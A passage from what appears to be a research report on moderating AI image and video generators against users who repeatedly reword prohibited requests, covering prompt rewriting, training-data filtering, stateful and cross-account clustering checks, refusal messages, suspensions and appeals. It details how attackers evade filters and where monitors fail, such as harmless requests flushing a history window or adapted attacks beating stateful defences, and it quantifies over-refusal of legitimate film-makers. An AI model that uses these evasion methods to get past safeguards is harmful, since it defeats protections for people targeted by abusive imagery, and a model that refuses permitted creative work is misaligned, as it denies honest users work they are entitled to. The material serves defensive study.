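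Those false refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers looked for prompts likely to trigger refusals. The trade-off also isn't fixed. DALL·E 3's developer version responded safely to 67.4 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 57.5 percent for Google's Imagen 3, and it also refused fewer harmless prompts (18.5 percent, compared with 29.1 percent).

### Rewriting the prompt

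A service can rewrite a risky prompt instead of refusing it. A rewriter that works from the text alone has to predict what the generator will make, and a prompt that looks safe can still produce a harmful picture.

In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) let the prompt rewriter see the generated image. The generator makes an image from the user's prompt. A model that reads both text and images compares the image with the original request, then either accepts it or writes a new prompt for the generator to try, up to a fixed limit. The service revises the prompt repeatedly, much as a persistent user does, but to make the result safer.

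They tested this on an old image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, with prompts known to produce inappropriate images.

| Method | Inappropriate images |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 49% |
| Earlier rewriter that saw only the text | 24% |
| New method, one revision | 18% |
| New method, up to three revisions | 13% |

Most of the improvement came from the first revision, and later ones made the images match the user's request slightly less well. The small rewriting model accepted an image within three revisions in only about 15 percent of cases. Otherwise, the system returned the last image without checking it. A larger model accepted 89 percent and stayed closer to the user's request, but 16 percent of its images were still inappropriate. A public service should refuse the request when it runs out of revisions, or at least put the last result through an output filter.

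Three revisions can mean generating four images for one request. For video, the extra computation and waiting time would be much greater. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) reduces the extra computation by having a language model compare possible rewrites before the generator makes anything. The system changes only prompts it flags as risky, then checks the finished image. On one set of risky prompts, it cut the score for inappropriate content from 0.36 to 0.06, while results for ordinary prompts hardly changed. But like the earlier method, it returns the last image if every attempt fails.

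Lee and colleagues also proved a limit on what any rewriting can achieve. Let u be the average risk score, from 0 to 1, of the images that the unmodified generator makes from a prompt, and u′ the average after the intervention. Then

u′ ≥ u − d,

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of images. If half of the original images are prohibited and the company wants to reduce that to a tenth, d must be at least 0.4. The service can't make risky prompts much safer without changing what users get, so it should leave safe prompts alone.

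Rewriting can also distort harmless requests. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to rewrite prompts that had triggered false refusals. Human raters found that only 66.2 percent of the rewritten prompts in the sexual category and 44.0 percent in the illegal activities category kept their original meaning. Rewriting cut Imagen 3's refusals in the illegal activities category from 48 to 2 percent, but many users would have received an image that didn't match their request.

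Rewriting prompts is harder for video because the harmful event may develop in later frames without appearing in the prompt. The rewriter therefore has to predict how the scene will unfold. According to *TrajShield*, developers have mostly carried over methods from image generators with little change.

A user who gets a harmless video instead of the prohibited one can still learn from it and try again. If the service doesn't record its rewrites, it also loses evidence that the user keeps asking for prohibited content.

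### Removing harmful material from training data

Companies can also make a generator less able to produce prohibited content. OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material, along with some hate symbols, from Sora's training data. It also filtered explicit content from the training data for Images 2.5.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by training the same image generator on different sets of pictures and testing each version with 10,000 prompts, 90 percent of them adversarial.

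| Training data | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe images | 26.4% |
| 1.2% unsafe images, as in the original collection | 20.6% |
| No images that one classifier considered unsafe | 16.6% |
| No images that any of four classifiers considered unsafe | 13.6% |
| No unsafe images according to one classifier, then extra training on safe images | 25.3% |

Removing unsafe images from the training data had no measurable effect on picture quality, but even with the strictest filtering, the generator still produced a substantial share of unsafe images. The classifiers had missed far too few unsafe training images to explain this. Friedrich and colleagues concluded that the generator could probably create unsafe images by combining things it had learned from safe ones. Replacing the part that interprets the prompt with a version trained for safety cut the rate of unsafe images from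 16.6 to 9.6 percent.

Further training on safe pictures undid the gain, possibly because it made the generator more capable. A company therefore needs to test the final model, even if it filtered the original data carefully.

Removing the unsafe images from the original collection reduced the rate of unsafe outputs for adversarial prompts alone from 22.8 to 18.3 percent. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the average number needed to get an unsafe image would rise only from 4.4 to 5.5. The effect was strongest for nudity and sexual content. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with the amount of unsafe training data, perhaps because they depend more on context.

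Removing training data, unlike adding filters, still has some effect if the model leaves the company's service. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) traced most AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent to a few open-weights models trained on data that included pornography. They found no evidence of similar large-scale misuse of DALL·E 2, which OpenAI trained on filtered data. But OpenAI also kept that model on its own service, so the comparison can't show how much the data filtering contributed.

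Developers can also edit a finished model so that it no longer draws a particular subject. *Moderator* (2024) describes one such system and a test of it with 32 people, who had 15 attempts at each task. The researchers used mostly harmless subjects as stand-ins for prohibited ones. Everyone soon succeeded with the original model, but 65 percent failed with the edited one, and the rest needed 8.3 times as many attempts as they had with the original.

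This is useful evidence because real people reworded their prompts after seeing the results. But success earned them only an extra dollar, so they had little reason to persist. Each edit covers a limited set of subjects, and adding more edits made unrelated pictures worse.

### How much a refusal should explain

A service can also slow users down by revealing less about why a request failed. A numerical score would especially help someone trying to get past a filter, because it would show whether each change brought the prompt closer to passing. A score from 1 to 100 could provide up to 6.6 bits of information per attempt, compared with at most one bit for a yes or no. Google Cloud shows developers some safety scores but withholds those of certain sensitive filters, according to its *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*.

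Telling users which rule they broke reveals less than showing them a score, and it helps honest users more. Veo's support codes identify the rule, and Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* also explains how to tell whether the input or the output failed. An honest customer can then decide whether to change the prompt or generate the video again. In *Need assistance*, the forum user LetsPlay quoted a Veo refusal that gave a code and advised rephrasing the prompt, so Google was encouraging the same behaviour that makes persistent misuse hard to recognise.

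A vague refusal doesn't stop honest users from retrying either. In *Harmless prompt blocked for safety, still counted against quota*, unmarco reported that Veo 2 blocked slight variations of a prompt about old shopfronts three times without a useful explanation. Each attempt used some of the user's quota. Someone on the forum replied that the same prompt had worked in another Google tool. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), researchers testing AI tools for interactive stories also had harmless prompts refused. Some passed on a retry, and others only after the researchers added context.

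Research on social media suggests that explaining why a post was removed can improve behaviour. Jhaver and co-authors found that people who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) cites another study in which people who received explanations tended to improve their later posts. Many of those people presumably wanted to follow the rules, so the findings may not apply to someone deliberately looking for a gap in a filter.

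A reasonable compromise is for the service to name the broad rule behind a refusal and say whether the problem was in the prompt, the uploaded file or the finished video, without revealing the score, word or frame that triggered it. The service should also distinguish safety refusals from technical faults and let users appeal. It could say less about refusals in the most serious categories, such as the sexual abuse of children, where the risk of helping an offender outweighs the inconvenience to others.

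None of these sources measures how much a vague refusal slows down a persistent user. A company could find out by giving testers the same goals and number of attempts but different refusal messages, then comparing how often they succeed.

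## Moderation that uses the history of requests

Stateless checks judge each request alone, while stateful checks also use a record of earlier ones. Sabolić and colleagues define both formally. Let x_t be the request that arrives at step t. A stateless check C reaches its verdict from that request alone:

C(x_t) = 0 or 1,

where 1 means that the service rejects the request. A stateful check also uses S_(t−1), the record that the service has stored so far:

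C_s(x_t, S_(t−1)) = 0 or 1.

After each request, the service updates the record by some rule U, starting from an empty record S_0:

S_t = U(S_(t−1), x_t).

The designer decides what the record contains, whose requests it covers and how long it lasts. The record could be a single number for each user, a list of past prompts, or groups of similar requests from everyone on the service.

### The idea's origin in image recognition

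*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed stateful checks for image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, but an attacker who can't see inside the classifier usually has to submit thousands of nearly identical pictures to find those changes. Doctored pictures are hard to recognise one at a time, so the checks look for a series of nearly identical submissions.

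Chen and colleagues' check converts each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists, and stores each user's lists. When a new picture arrives, the check finds the 50 most similar ones in that user's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the check flags the user. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the check would flag 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures.

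In the test, two standard attacks needed an average of about 14,700 and 325,000 pictures to succeed, and the check flagged them an average of 288 and 6,377 times, respectively. Both attacks succeeded every time because the test let them continue after each detection. On a service that closed an account whenever the check flagged it, the attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

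This design would act too late for video. It can't flag anyone who has sent fewer than 50 requests, and a user with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

Similar requests are also weaker evidence of misuse on a generator than on a classifier. Honest users had little reason to send a classifier thousands of near copies, but Sabolić and colleagues note that chatbot users often send similar requests for innocent reasons. Video users do so even more, since OpenAI's guide told them to change one thing at a time. A stateful check for video therefore has to consider what users are asking for in their similar requests.

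Even for classifiers, a looser definition of "similar" detects more attacks but also flags more innocent users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these checks can detect, and shows how the limits depend on the similarity measure.

As Chen and colleagues acknowledged, their check also can't detect an attack that someone has prepared entirely elsewhere.

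### Recent requests and running scores

The simplest record is a window of a user's last few dozen requests, which a model processes together. It needs little storage, and old requests drop out automatically.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a window of this kind on text requests to chatbots. It worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful, but much less well when harmful requests were rare, because harmless ones pushed them out of the window. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since someone who makes 100 clips a day replaces everything in a 50-request window twice a day.

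A running score forgets more gradually. Suppose a classifier gives each request a suspicion score s_t between 0 and 1, and the service calculates

S_t = 0.9 S_(t−1) + s_t,

starting from zero. It raises an alarm when S_t reaches 4. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real service. Each new request reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, so a request loses half its weight after about seven more.

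| User | Score of every request | Total after 5 requests | After 10 | After 20 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rewording a prohibited request | 0.6 | 2.46 | 3.91 | 5.27 | 11th request |
| Horror film-maker | 0.45 | 1.84 | 2.93 | 3.95 | 21st request |
| Maker of travel clips | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 | Never |

A stateless filter with a threshold of 0.7 would pass every request in the table. The running score separates the first user from the third because repeated scores of 0.6 accumulate faster than they decay. If every request scores s, the running score approaches 10s, so steady scores of 0.4 or less never trigger the alarm.

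The film-maker has broken no rule, but the classifier scores fake blood and screaming as somewhat suspicious every time. Adding up the scores can average out random errors, but it makes a consistent error like this one larger.

Raising the alarm level to 5 would spare the film-maker, whose total can never exceed 4.5. But the alarm would go off at the persistent user's 18th request instead of the 11th. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success and the alarm stopped the user for good, the user's chance of getting a prohibited video before the alarm would rise from 40 to 58 percent. A better classifier would avoid this trade-off. If it scored the film-maker's requests at 0.35, the total would stay below 3.5, and the alarm level could remain at 4.

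The service also has to decide how much a refusal should count. If every refusal added 0.6, a user whose harmless colour grade kept being refused would set off the alarm on the 11th try.

### A buffer of the most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues replaced the window with a buffer to stop harmless requests from pushing out harmful ones. A classifier scores how suspicious each prompt is, and the service keeps up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring prompts, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a second model reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious prompt, and assesses whether the user is trying to do something harmful. If so, the service refuses that user's later requests.

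The buffer was tested on split requests. The harmful prompts came from questions that leading chatbots consistently refused, and the harmless ones came from similar questions that the chatbots almost always answered. Each simulated user had 10 to 400 earlier requests.

Brown and colleagues measured the results by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged at each threshold. AUC equals the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

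| Model reading the requests | AUC without the buffer | AUC with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, a small safety model given extra training for this task | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model did worse at first but much better by the end, probably because it was better at working out what a list of prompts had in common. A company that stores request history but gives it to a weak model may therefore gain little.

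With an AUC of 0.86, the detector still ranks about one in seven pairs in the wrong order. Adding more harmless requests to the harmful users' histories led to many more false alarms with every model tested. The buffer also depends on the service linking requests to the same person, which is harder if that person has several accounts.

### Similar requests across accounts

A service can also link requests by their content, even when they come from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for AI agents that write and run code. It is meant to catch attackers who spread a hacking task across many accounts.

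An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system adds the request to the cluster with the most similar contents. If no cluster is close enough, the request starts a new one. The system then adds up the highest suspicion scores in the cluster. If the total passes a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review even if no single request would.

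The researchers hid attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
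| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering helped in both cases, but both monitors did worse when harmful requests were rarer. A public video service may have far more than 100 harmless sessions for each harmful one.

Six testers then spent two months attacking the system, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. The check caught testers who split up tasks and also those who reworded prohibited requests, because testers reused variations of the same attack in new sessions and accounts. The more related activity the system had processed in other sessions, the more often it flagged a harmful request.

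The testers also found that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause many false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries. A service that keeps this kind of record needs rules for storing and deleting entries.

Sabolić and colleagues used the same basic design against iterative prompt adjustment. Once a cluster contains five requests, a second model reviews it. If the model classifies the cluster as an attack, the service rejects every later request that falls into it. This review can't happen before the fifth similar request, so a user with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt would have about a 19 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the first four.

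Two automated attacks were tested on the same 35 prohibited goals, one with a budget of 9,600 requests per goal and the other with 250,000. Against a stateless check, one attack succeeded on 77 percent of the goals and the other on 80 percent. With clustering, those rates fell to 0 and 9 percent (three goals). Part of the reason is that every further attempt in a blocked cluster gets the same refusal, which gives the attack no new information.

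When Sabolić and colleagues adapted the attacks to the stateful defence, they succeeded up to 100 percent of the time. The results against unadapted attacks therefore better indicate how the defence would handle users who don't know about it than how it would handle experts.

Clustering also blocked 3.5 percent of harmless requests, compared with 0.35 percent for the stateless check. If a service received a million harmless requests a day, that would mean 35,000 false refusals instead of 3,500. Some would be hard to explain, since blocking a cluster can stop a harmless request because of what other users asked for. A service could reduce the harm by sending requests in a suspicious cluster to a slower, more careful check instead of refusing them all.

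The tests used general-purpose models with written instructions, and models trained for moderation might make fewer mistakes. Sabolić and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the filter let the request through, whether or not a chatbot would then have given a harmful answer. All the results from Brown, Sabolić and their colleagues concern text, so none of the rates can be applied to video.

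### Reviewing the memory of a conversation

Conversational image systems already keep a record of earlier requests so that they can interpret later ones. If a user asks for a red coat and then says "make it longer", the system has to remember the coat. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes three common kinds of memory. One keeps the whole conversation, another replaces it with a running summary, and the third retrieves the earlier messages most relevant to the new one.

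A filter can check this memory just before the system makes the image. The whole conversation gives the filter the most information, but the important parts become harder to pick out as the conversation grows. A summary is shorter but may leave out a detail that matters for safety. Retrieval can miss an earlier message that seems irrelevant to the latest request but changes what that request means.

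Zhao and colleagues added a memory check to a simulated image service that already had input and output filters. They then ran an automated attack that spread each prohibited request over several messages. The check reduced the attack's success rate only from 32.3 to 27.7 percent on one set of prompts and from 28.7 to 21.3 percent on another. The researchers suggest that the moderation model may fail to detect a prohibited scene even when the memory contains every part of it.

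In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a different reviewer. They studied short picture stories in which each image looks ordinary but the sequence conveys a hateful message. They adapted 55 such stories from an online forum and tried them on five conversational image models from Google and OpenAI, in two languages and three visual styles.

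Prompts that a model refused were sent once more, unchanged. Only 2.2 to 6.2 percent of the stories failed because the model didn't produce every picture. Human judges found the message hateful in 80.4 to 99.0 percent of the completed stories, depending on the model.

Leng and colleagues then put a separate AI model in front of the generator. Before each new image, this model checked all the user's prompts so far for a developing hateful story and stopped the session if it found one.

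| What the reviewing model saw | Hateful stories caught | Harmless stories stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts so far | 97.3% | 1.82% |
| All prompts so far and a first image supplied by the user | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| The finished images in order, without the prompts | 67.5% | 0.2% |

The same model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, produced all three results. The point of a story was apparently clearer from the prompts than from the finished pictures, although the test sets and instructions differed. The share caught rose to 80.2 percent when a model first described the finished pictures and then judged the description, but this was still well below the results with prompts.

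The test was demanding because the harmless stories were close copies of the hateful ones with the hateful meaning removed. It was also small. The first row comes from 110 hateful and 110 harmless stories, so the 1.82 percent rate represents two false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 6 percent. The second row covers 990 harmless sets of images, but these are versions of only 55 stories.

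Two differences could explain why Leng's check did so much better than Zhao's. Leng and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for hateful intent across the conversation, while Zhao and colleagues used a general moderation model. Leng's stories also followed fixed scripts, while Zhao's attack changed its approach after each refusal. A persistent user also changes approach after a refusal, so Leng's 97.3 percent is probably too optimistic for that kind of user.

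### When the alarm should come

A stateful check can identify the right users but act at the wrong time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested the timing of alarms on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In each harmful transcript, they marked the period from the agent's first harmful step until it achieved the harmful goal. An alarm counted as well timed only if it came within that period.

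Of the 17 versions of a monitor tested, the best kind had an AUC of 0.95 on split requests, but all 17 were poor at raising the alarm within the right period. A high AUC can hide this problem because recognising a harmful conversation raises the score even after the damage is done.

For a video service, the period ends when the user receives the prohibited clip. If the user in the running-score example succeeds on the sixth attempt, an alarm on the 11th is too late to prevent delivery of that clip. The service can still use the alarm to block further clips and check those it has already delivered.

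Video generators have one advantage over chatbots because the service can review the history of requests while it makes the clip, then withhold the clip if the review finds a problem. OpenAI's slower check of individual Sora requests works the same way.

You (2026), in *Surviving the Unseen*, proposes acting sooner by measuring how a conversation is moving. You works in trust and safety at Google but presents the idea as a personal view. The system represents each turn, with its text and images, as a point, then measures the distance D_t between that point and normal use. It also calculates how quickly the change in distance is growing:

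a_t = D_t − 2D_(t−1) + D_(t−2).

You argues that a creative user may jump to an unusual subject but will then settle there, so a_t falls to zero or below. An attacker who keeps escalating will move away faster and faster, so a_t stays positive. Distances of 1, 2 and 4, for example, give a_t = 1.

The argument is mathematical, and its central assumption is doubtful for iterative prompt adjustment. Someone who moves away from normal use at a steady pace, with distances of 1, 2 and 3, has an a_t of zero. So does someone who keeps rewording the same prohibited request at a constant distance from normal use. The measure could be a useful extra signal for gradual escalation, but on its own it would miss much of the persistent prompting that matters here.

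### What a video service would need to record

No one appears to have published a test of a stateful check on a video generator. Leng's picture stories are the closest equivalent, but they have no movement or sound and contain at most five images. The record is also simpler in the text studies than it would be for video, because a stored prompt contains everything the user submitted.

In the formal definition, the service updates its record from the request alone. That isn't enough for a video generator, because the same prompt can produce different clips. The update needs a third input, v_t, for what happened to the request:

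S_t = U(S_(t−1), x_t, v_t).

Here x_t includes the prompt and any seed media, while v_t includes the finished video, if there is one, and the filters' verdicts.

| Part of the record | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Prompts, as the user typed them and as the service rewrote them | Whether the user keeps asking for the same thing, even if rewriting makes each request look harmless |
| Seed media, with links between each clip and the one it came from | What a short instruction refers to, and how a series of edits has changed the scene |
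| Outputs, including frames in order, sound and a written description | How close each attempt came to a prohibited result |
| Refusals, with the rule and the filter responsible | Whether the user has met repeated safety refusals or just technical faults |

Clustering requests by their prompts alone would work poorly. If thousands of users type "make him look older", a system that compares only text will group their requests, even if their videos have nothing in common. It may also separate two edits of the same clip because one changes the lighting and the other a character's clothes. The service would do better to compare descriptions of the whole scene that each edit would produce.

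Media that the user supplies with the first request need to stay in the record for later requests. In Leng's test with a user-supplied first image, the reviewing model received the image itself at every turn, not just a text summary, so that it could relate each new instruction to the image. Ma and colleagues showed with image-and-prompt pairs that this matters for video too.

A moderation system can also keep a record for each file instead of each user, as Sora 2 did for uploads that seemed to show a minor. Counting how often people use each file could reveal heavy misuse even if no filter had ever refused a request.

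The stored outputs have to stay in order. Cao and colleagues proved that a check which ignores the order of frames can't distinguish a harmful clip from a harmless one made by shuffling the same frames. The same applies to clips that a user makes separately and joins together, so the record should show the order of the segments and what happens across each join.

The reviewing model must also be able to use what the service stores. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for generators that produce video with sound, compares several safety models, two of which read only text. Three others read text and images, but the researchers gave them only the text from requests that combined text with a video. A service that used one of these five would gain nothing from keeping seed clips unless it first converted them into written descriptions or, for the three that accept images, still frames.

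Keeping all this material creates a privacy risk, particularly when users upload pictures of people. Chen and colleagues reduced both the risk and the storage cost by saving only 256 numbers to represent each picture, about a twelfth as many as the picture itself contains. A video service could save one such list for each second of a clip, along with a short description, and delete the original sooner. But a reviewer handling an appeal may need to see the clip, so the service would have to keep the originals of disputed requests for longer.

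Researchers testing a stateful video check would need complete sessions from legitimate creators as well as sessions that pursue prohibited goals. Unrelated harmless prompts, each sent once, would rarely trigger a check that depends on repetition. The test should include film-makers who work on violent scenes within the rules, people who make 20 or more versions of a shot, and users who retry after a false refusal. The researchers could then report how many of these sessions the check interrupts and how many attempts a persistent user can make before it acts.

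## Warnings, suspensions and usage limits

When a stateful check finds a suspicious series of requests, the company has to decide what to do about the account. Most large video services reserve the right to warn users, limit what they can do, or suspend them. They publish very little about how often they do this or whether it works.

### What the policies allow

Runway's suspension policy comes closest to a simple count of blocked requests. Runway warns API developers in *Content Moderation System* that it will suspend any account that makes "too many" requests its filters block, and advises them to run their own filter first. Each blocked request costs as many credits as a successful one.

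Vidu's *Content Moderation* has similar wording, but Vidu refunds blocked requests. It also lists "repeated attempts to resubmit a flagged input", which is very close to iterative prompt adjustment, as a ground for suspension. It does not explain how much a user must change a prompt before it counts as a new input.

According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for attempts to generate prohibited material or get around safety protections. A request can therefore count against a user even if it is refused. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* also lists attempts to circumvent filters as a reason for a warning. When its monitoring of Sora led to a penalty, OpenAI notified the user and let them respond.

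The community guidelines that Kling AI (2026) adopted in September let the company act on "abnormal use" that its algorithms identify, but do not mention repeated attempts. The broader terms of service that Kling AI (2026) published in April let the company close an account at any time and for any reason. The acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026), as Grok's maker now calls itself, bans adversarial prompting and circumventing rate limits or safeguards, with an exception for authorised testers.

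The table compares what these companies tell users about enforcement. The Runway row comes from the company's *Account Suspensions for Usage Violations*, which covers Runway's own app.

| Service | Notice to the user | Possible action | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Not described | Temporary suspension or permanent termination | By email |
| Vidu | Not described | Suspension | Not described |
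| OpenAI | Warning | Restrictions or permanent deactivation | Link in the email, or a form |
| Google | In the product or by email | Restrictions on AI products or the Google account | Link in the notice |
| Kling AI | Not guaranteed | Suspension, blocking or deletion of the account | By email |
| SpaceXSI | Not described | Suspension or termination | Not described |

None of these policies gives the number of violations that leads to a suspension. Publishing the number would show persistent users how many attempts they could safely make, but honest film-makers can't judge when to stop retrying without it.

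Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets out more gradual steps for developers who use the Gemini API. Google may email the customer to ask about their use, limit access for a time, suspend it temporarily or, as a last resort, end it permanently. A temporary limit suits uncertain cases because it slows further attempts and is easy to reverse if the user turns out to be innocent.

### Whether enforcement works

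These documents describe what companies may do, but they contain no results. In its 2024 Sora system card, OpenAI said it intended to track how well its enforcement worked. In the 2025 system card, it reported that it was doing so, but neither card gives any figures.

The 52,222 suspensions that xAI reported in its lawsuit show that it acts against some accounts, but not how many prohibited videos the suspended users had already made or how many of them came back.

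A company could better judge whether a warning, suspension or usage limit works by counting how often users try to make prohibited videos before and after it. People who stop after a warning might have stopped anyway, so the company needs a comparison group. For minor violations, it could randomly assign users to be warned immediately or a few days later, then compare the two groups' attempts during the delay.

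Enforcement can also come too late. When a customer's requests to OpenAI's text models repeatedly reach a high-risk threshold, OpenAI sends a warning and cuts off access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. OpenAI currently applies these checks to biology and chemistry. The delay gives a business time to find one bad user among thousands. On a video service with the same delay and a limit of five clips a day, a user could make another 35 attempts. If each had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one prohibited video would be 83 percent.

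### Why counting refusals is risky

Suppose that a filter wrongly refuses 3 percent of harmless requests, and that these errors are independent. An honest user who makes 50 requests can expect one or two refusals. The chance of three or more is

1 − 0.97^50 − 50 × 0.03 × 0.97^49 − 1,225 × 0.03² × 0.97^48 ≈ 0.19.

The three subtracted terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two refusals. A service that suspended users after three refusals would therefore suspend about 19 percent of honest users who made 50 requests.

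The table shows the chance of at least three false refusals at the rates OpenAI measured for Sora 2's extremism (0.89 percent), violence (3 percent) and self-harm (5.4 percent) filters.

| False refusal rate | 10 requests | 50 requests | 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89% | Less than 0.1% | 1% | 26% |
| 3% | 0.3% | 19% | 94% |
| 5.4% | 1.4% | 51% | 99.9% |

Ordinary requests would probably trigger fewer false refusals than OpenAI's test prompts did, but heavy users would still eventually reach a fixed limit on refusals. The count therefore needs to cover a set period or be compared with the user's total number of requests.

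The problem is worse because persistent misuse is rare. In a hypothetical service, 10,000 users each make 50 requests, and 100 of these users persistently seek prohibited videos. If all 100 reach three refusals, and so do 19 percent of the others, the service will flag about 1,970 accounts, of which about 95 percent will belong to honest users.

Even if the limit is raised to ten refusals, some honest users are still likely to reach it, because real errors aren't independent. If the filter wrongly refuses 30 percent of a horror film-maker's requests, the film-maker has a 96 percent chance of reaching ten refusals in 50 requests. With independent errors at a rate of 3 percent, only about two honest users in a million would reach ten in the same number of requests.

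Retries also inflate the count of refusals. Someone who resubmits a blocked request to change the colour grade four times has five refusals on record, although the filter has made only one mistake.

### Severity, similarity and human review

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, describes in unusual detail how it scores customers when monitoring for abuse. The score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, how the behaviour changes over time, and whether it looks intentional, as repeated attempts to get past safeguards do.

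One clear request for sexual material involving a child is stronger grounds for action than a dozen borderline fight scenes. Severity also affects how to interpret similar attempts. A service could reasonably count several near-identical prompts that fail a borderline violence check as one incident, but if each version clearly asks for a sexual deepfake of the same person, the similarity is evidence that the user is pursuing a prohibited goal.

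A human reviewer can read the whole series of prompts and notice, for example, that a film-maker has been toning down a scene after each refusal. Microsoft normally has an AI model review flagged material first, and may bring in employees when the model's confidence is too low. Customers can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Microsoft lets some customers with confidential material opt out of human review, but warns that detection may then be less accurate.

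Reviewing all 1,970 accounts in the earlier example would take about 164 hours at five minutes each. A company would probably need to use severity and similarity to choose which accounts people review.

### Appeals

Human review is also important after a suspension, because a user suspended by mistake can lose money and access to their account. If Runway rejects an appeal, it cancels the user's plan without a refund and removes access to everything in the account. Kling doesn't refund fees after a suspension either. A restriction on a whole Google account could affect far more than video.

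In its appeal instructions, OpenAI asks users for the dates of any suspected account compromise and details of any charges they don't recognise, since someone else may have made the requests.

Appeals aren't always answered promptly. In *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported losing access without warning and then waiting more than 14 days for a reply that Google had promised within two business days. One complaint can't show how common such delays are, and none of the appeal pages gives a success rate or typical waiting time.

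Users should also be able to challenge a single refusal before it counts toward a suspension. According to Google Cloud, some Veo refusal messages include an invitation to send feedback if the user thinks the filter made a mistake. When a company agrees that a refusal was wrong, it should remove that refusal from the account's record.

### Several accounts

Account-level enforcement is much weaker if users can easily replace a closed account. Suppose a service closes each account after ten attempts, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of producing a prohibited video. A user then has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one such video with one account and a 79 percent chance with three.

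Kling prohibits mass registration, selling accounts and registering again after a ban, but it has to detect violations to enforce these rules. In cases of child sexual abuse material, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to consider banning offenders by email address, username and device ID, and to watch for people who try to get around enforcement. Banning a device can also affect innocent people who share it, such as family members or students in a computer lab.

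Requiring payment makes a new account more expensive and may help identify its owner, but it doesn't necessarily deter misuse. When xAI restricted Grok's image tool to paying subscribers in January, Ashley St Clair, one of the women targeted, told Fortune that many of the accounts involved were already verified.

### Resellers and end-user identifiers

Many people use a generator through another company's app. The app sends all its users' requests through one API account, so the company that runs the generator may not be able to tell those users apart.

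Both kinds of error can get worse when an app sends all its users' requests through one account. If 1,000 honest users each made ten requests and the filter wrongly refused 3 percent of them, the account would have about 300 refusals, enough to trigger many fixed limits. If another user then made 40 refused attempts, the account's refusal rate would rise only from 3.0 to 3.4 percent. A rule based on total refusals could penalize the whole app, while one based on the refusal rate could miss the persistent user.

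Apps can help by sending a stable code for each end user with every request. The code can be a hash, a string calculated from something like an email address, so the app doesn't have to send the address. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, warns that requests without such a code share one identity. A block that one person triggers can then affect all the app's users.

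Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes a similar system that passes the code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Vercel doesn't list Google's models, even though developers can use Gemini Omni through Vercel.

These codes only partly solve the problem, because the model provider depends on the app to use them properly. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends them but doesn't require them, and for people who haven't logged in it allows a session ID, which identifies a visit rather than a person. When Microsoft looks for abusive end users, it also relies on information that its customers choose to send.

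OpenAI can't currently unblock a code, even one blocked by mistake. It also asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. In OpenRouter's system, marking a registered user as inactive doesn't stop that user's requests, so the app has to block those requests itself.

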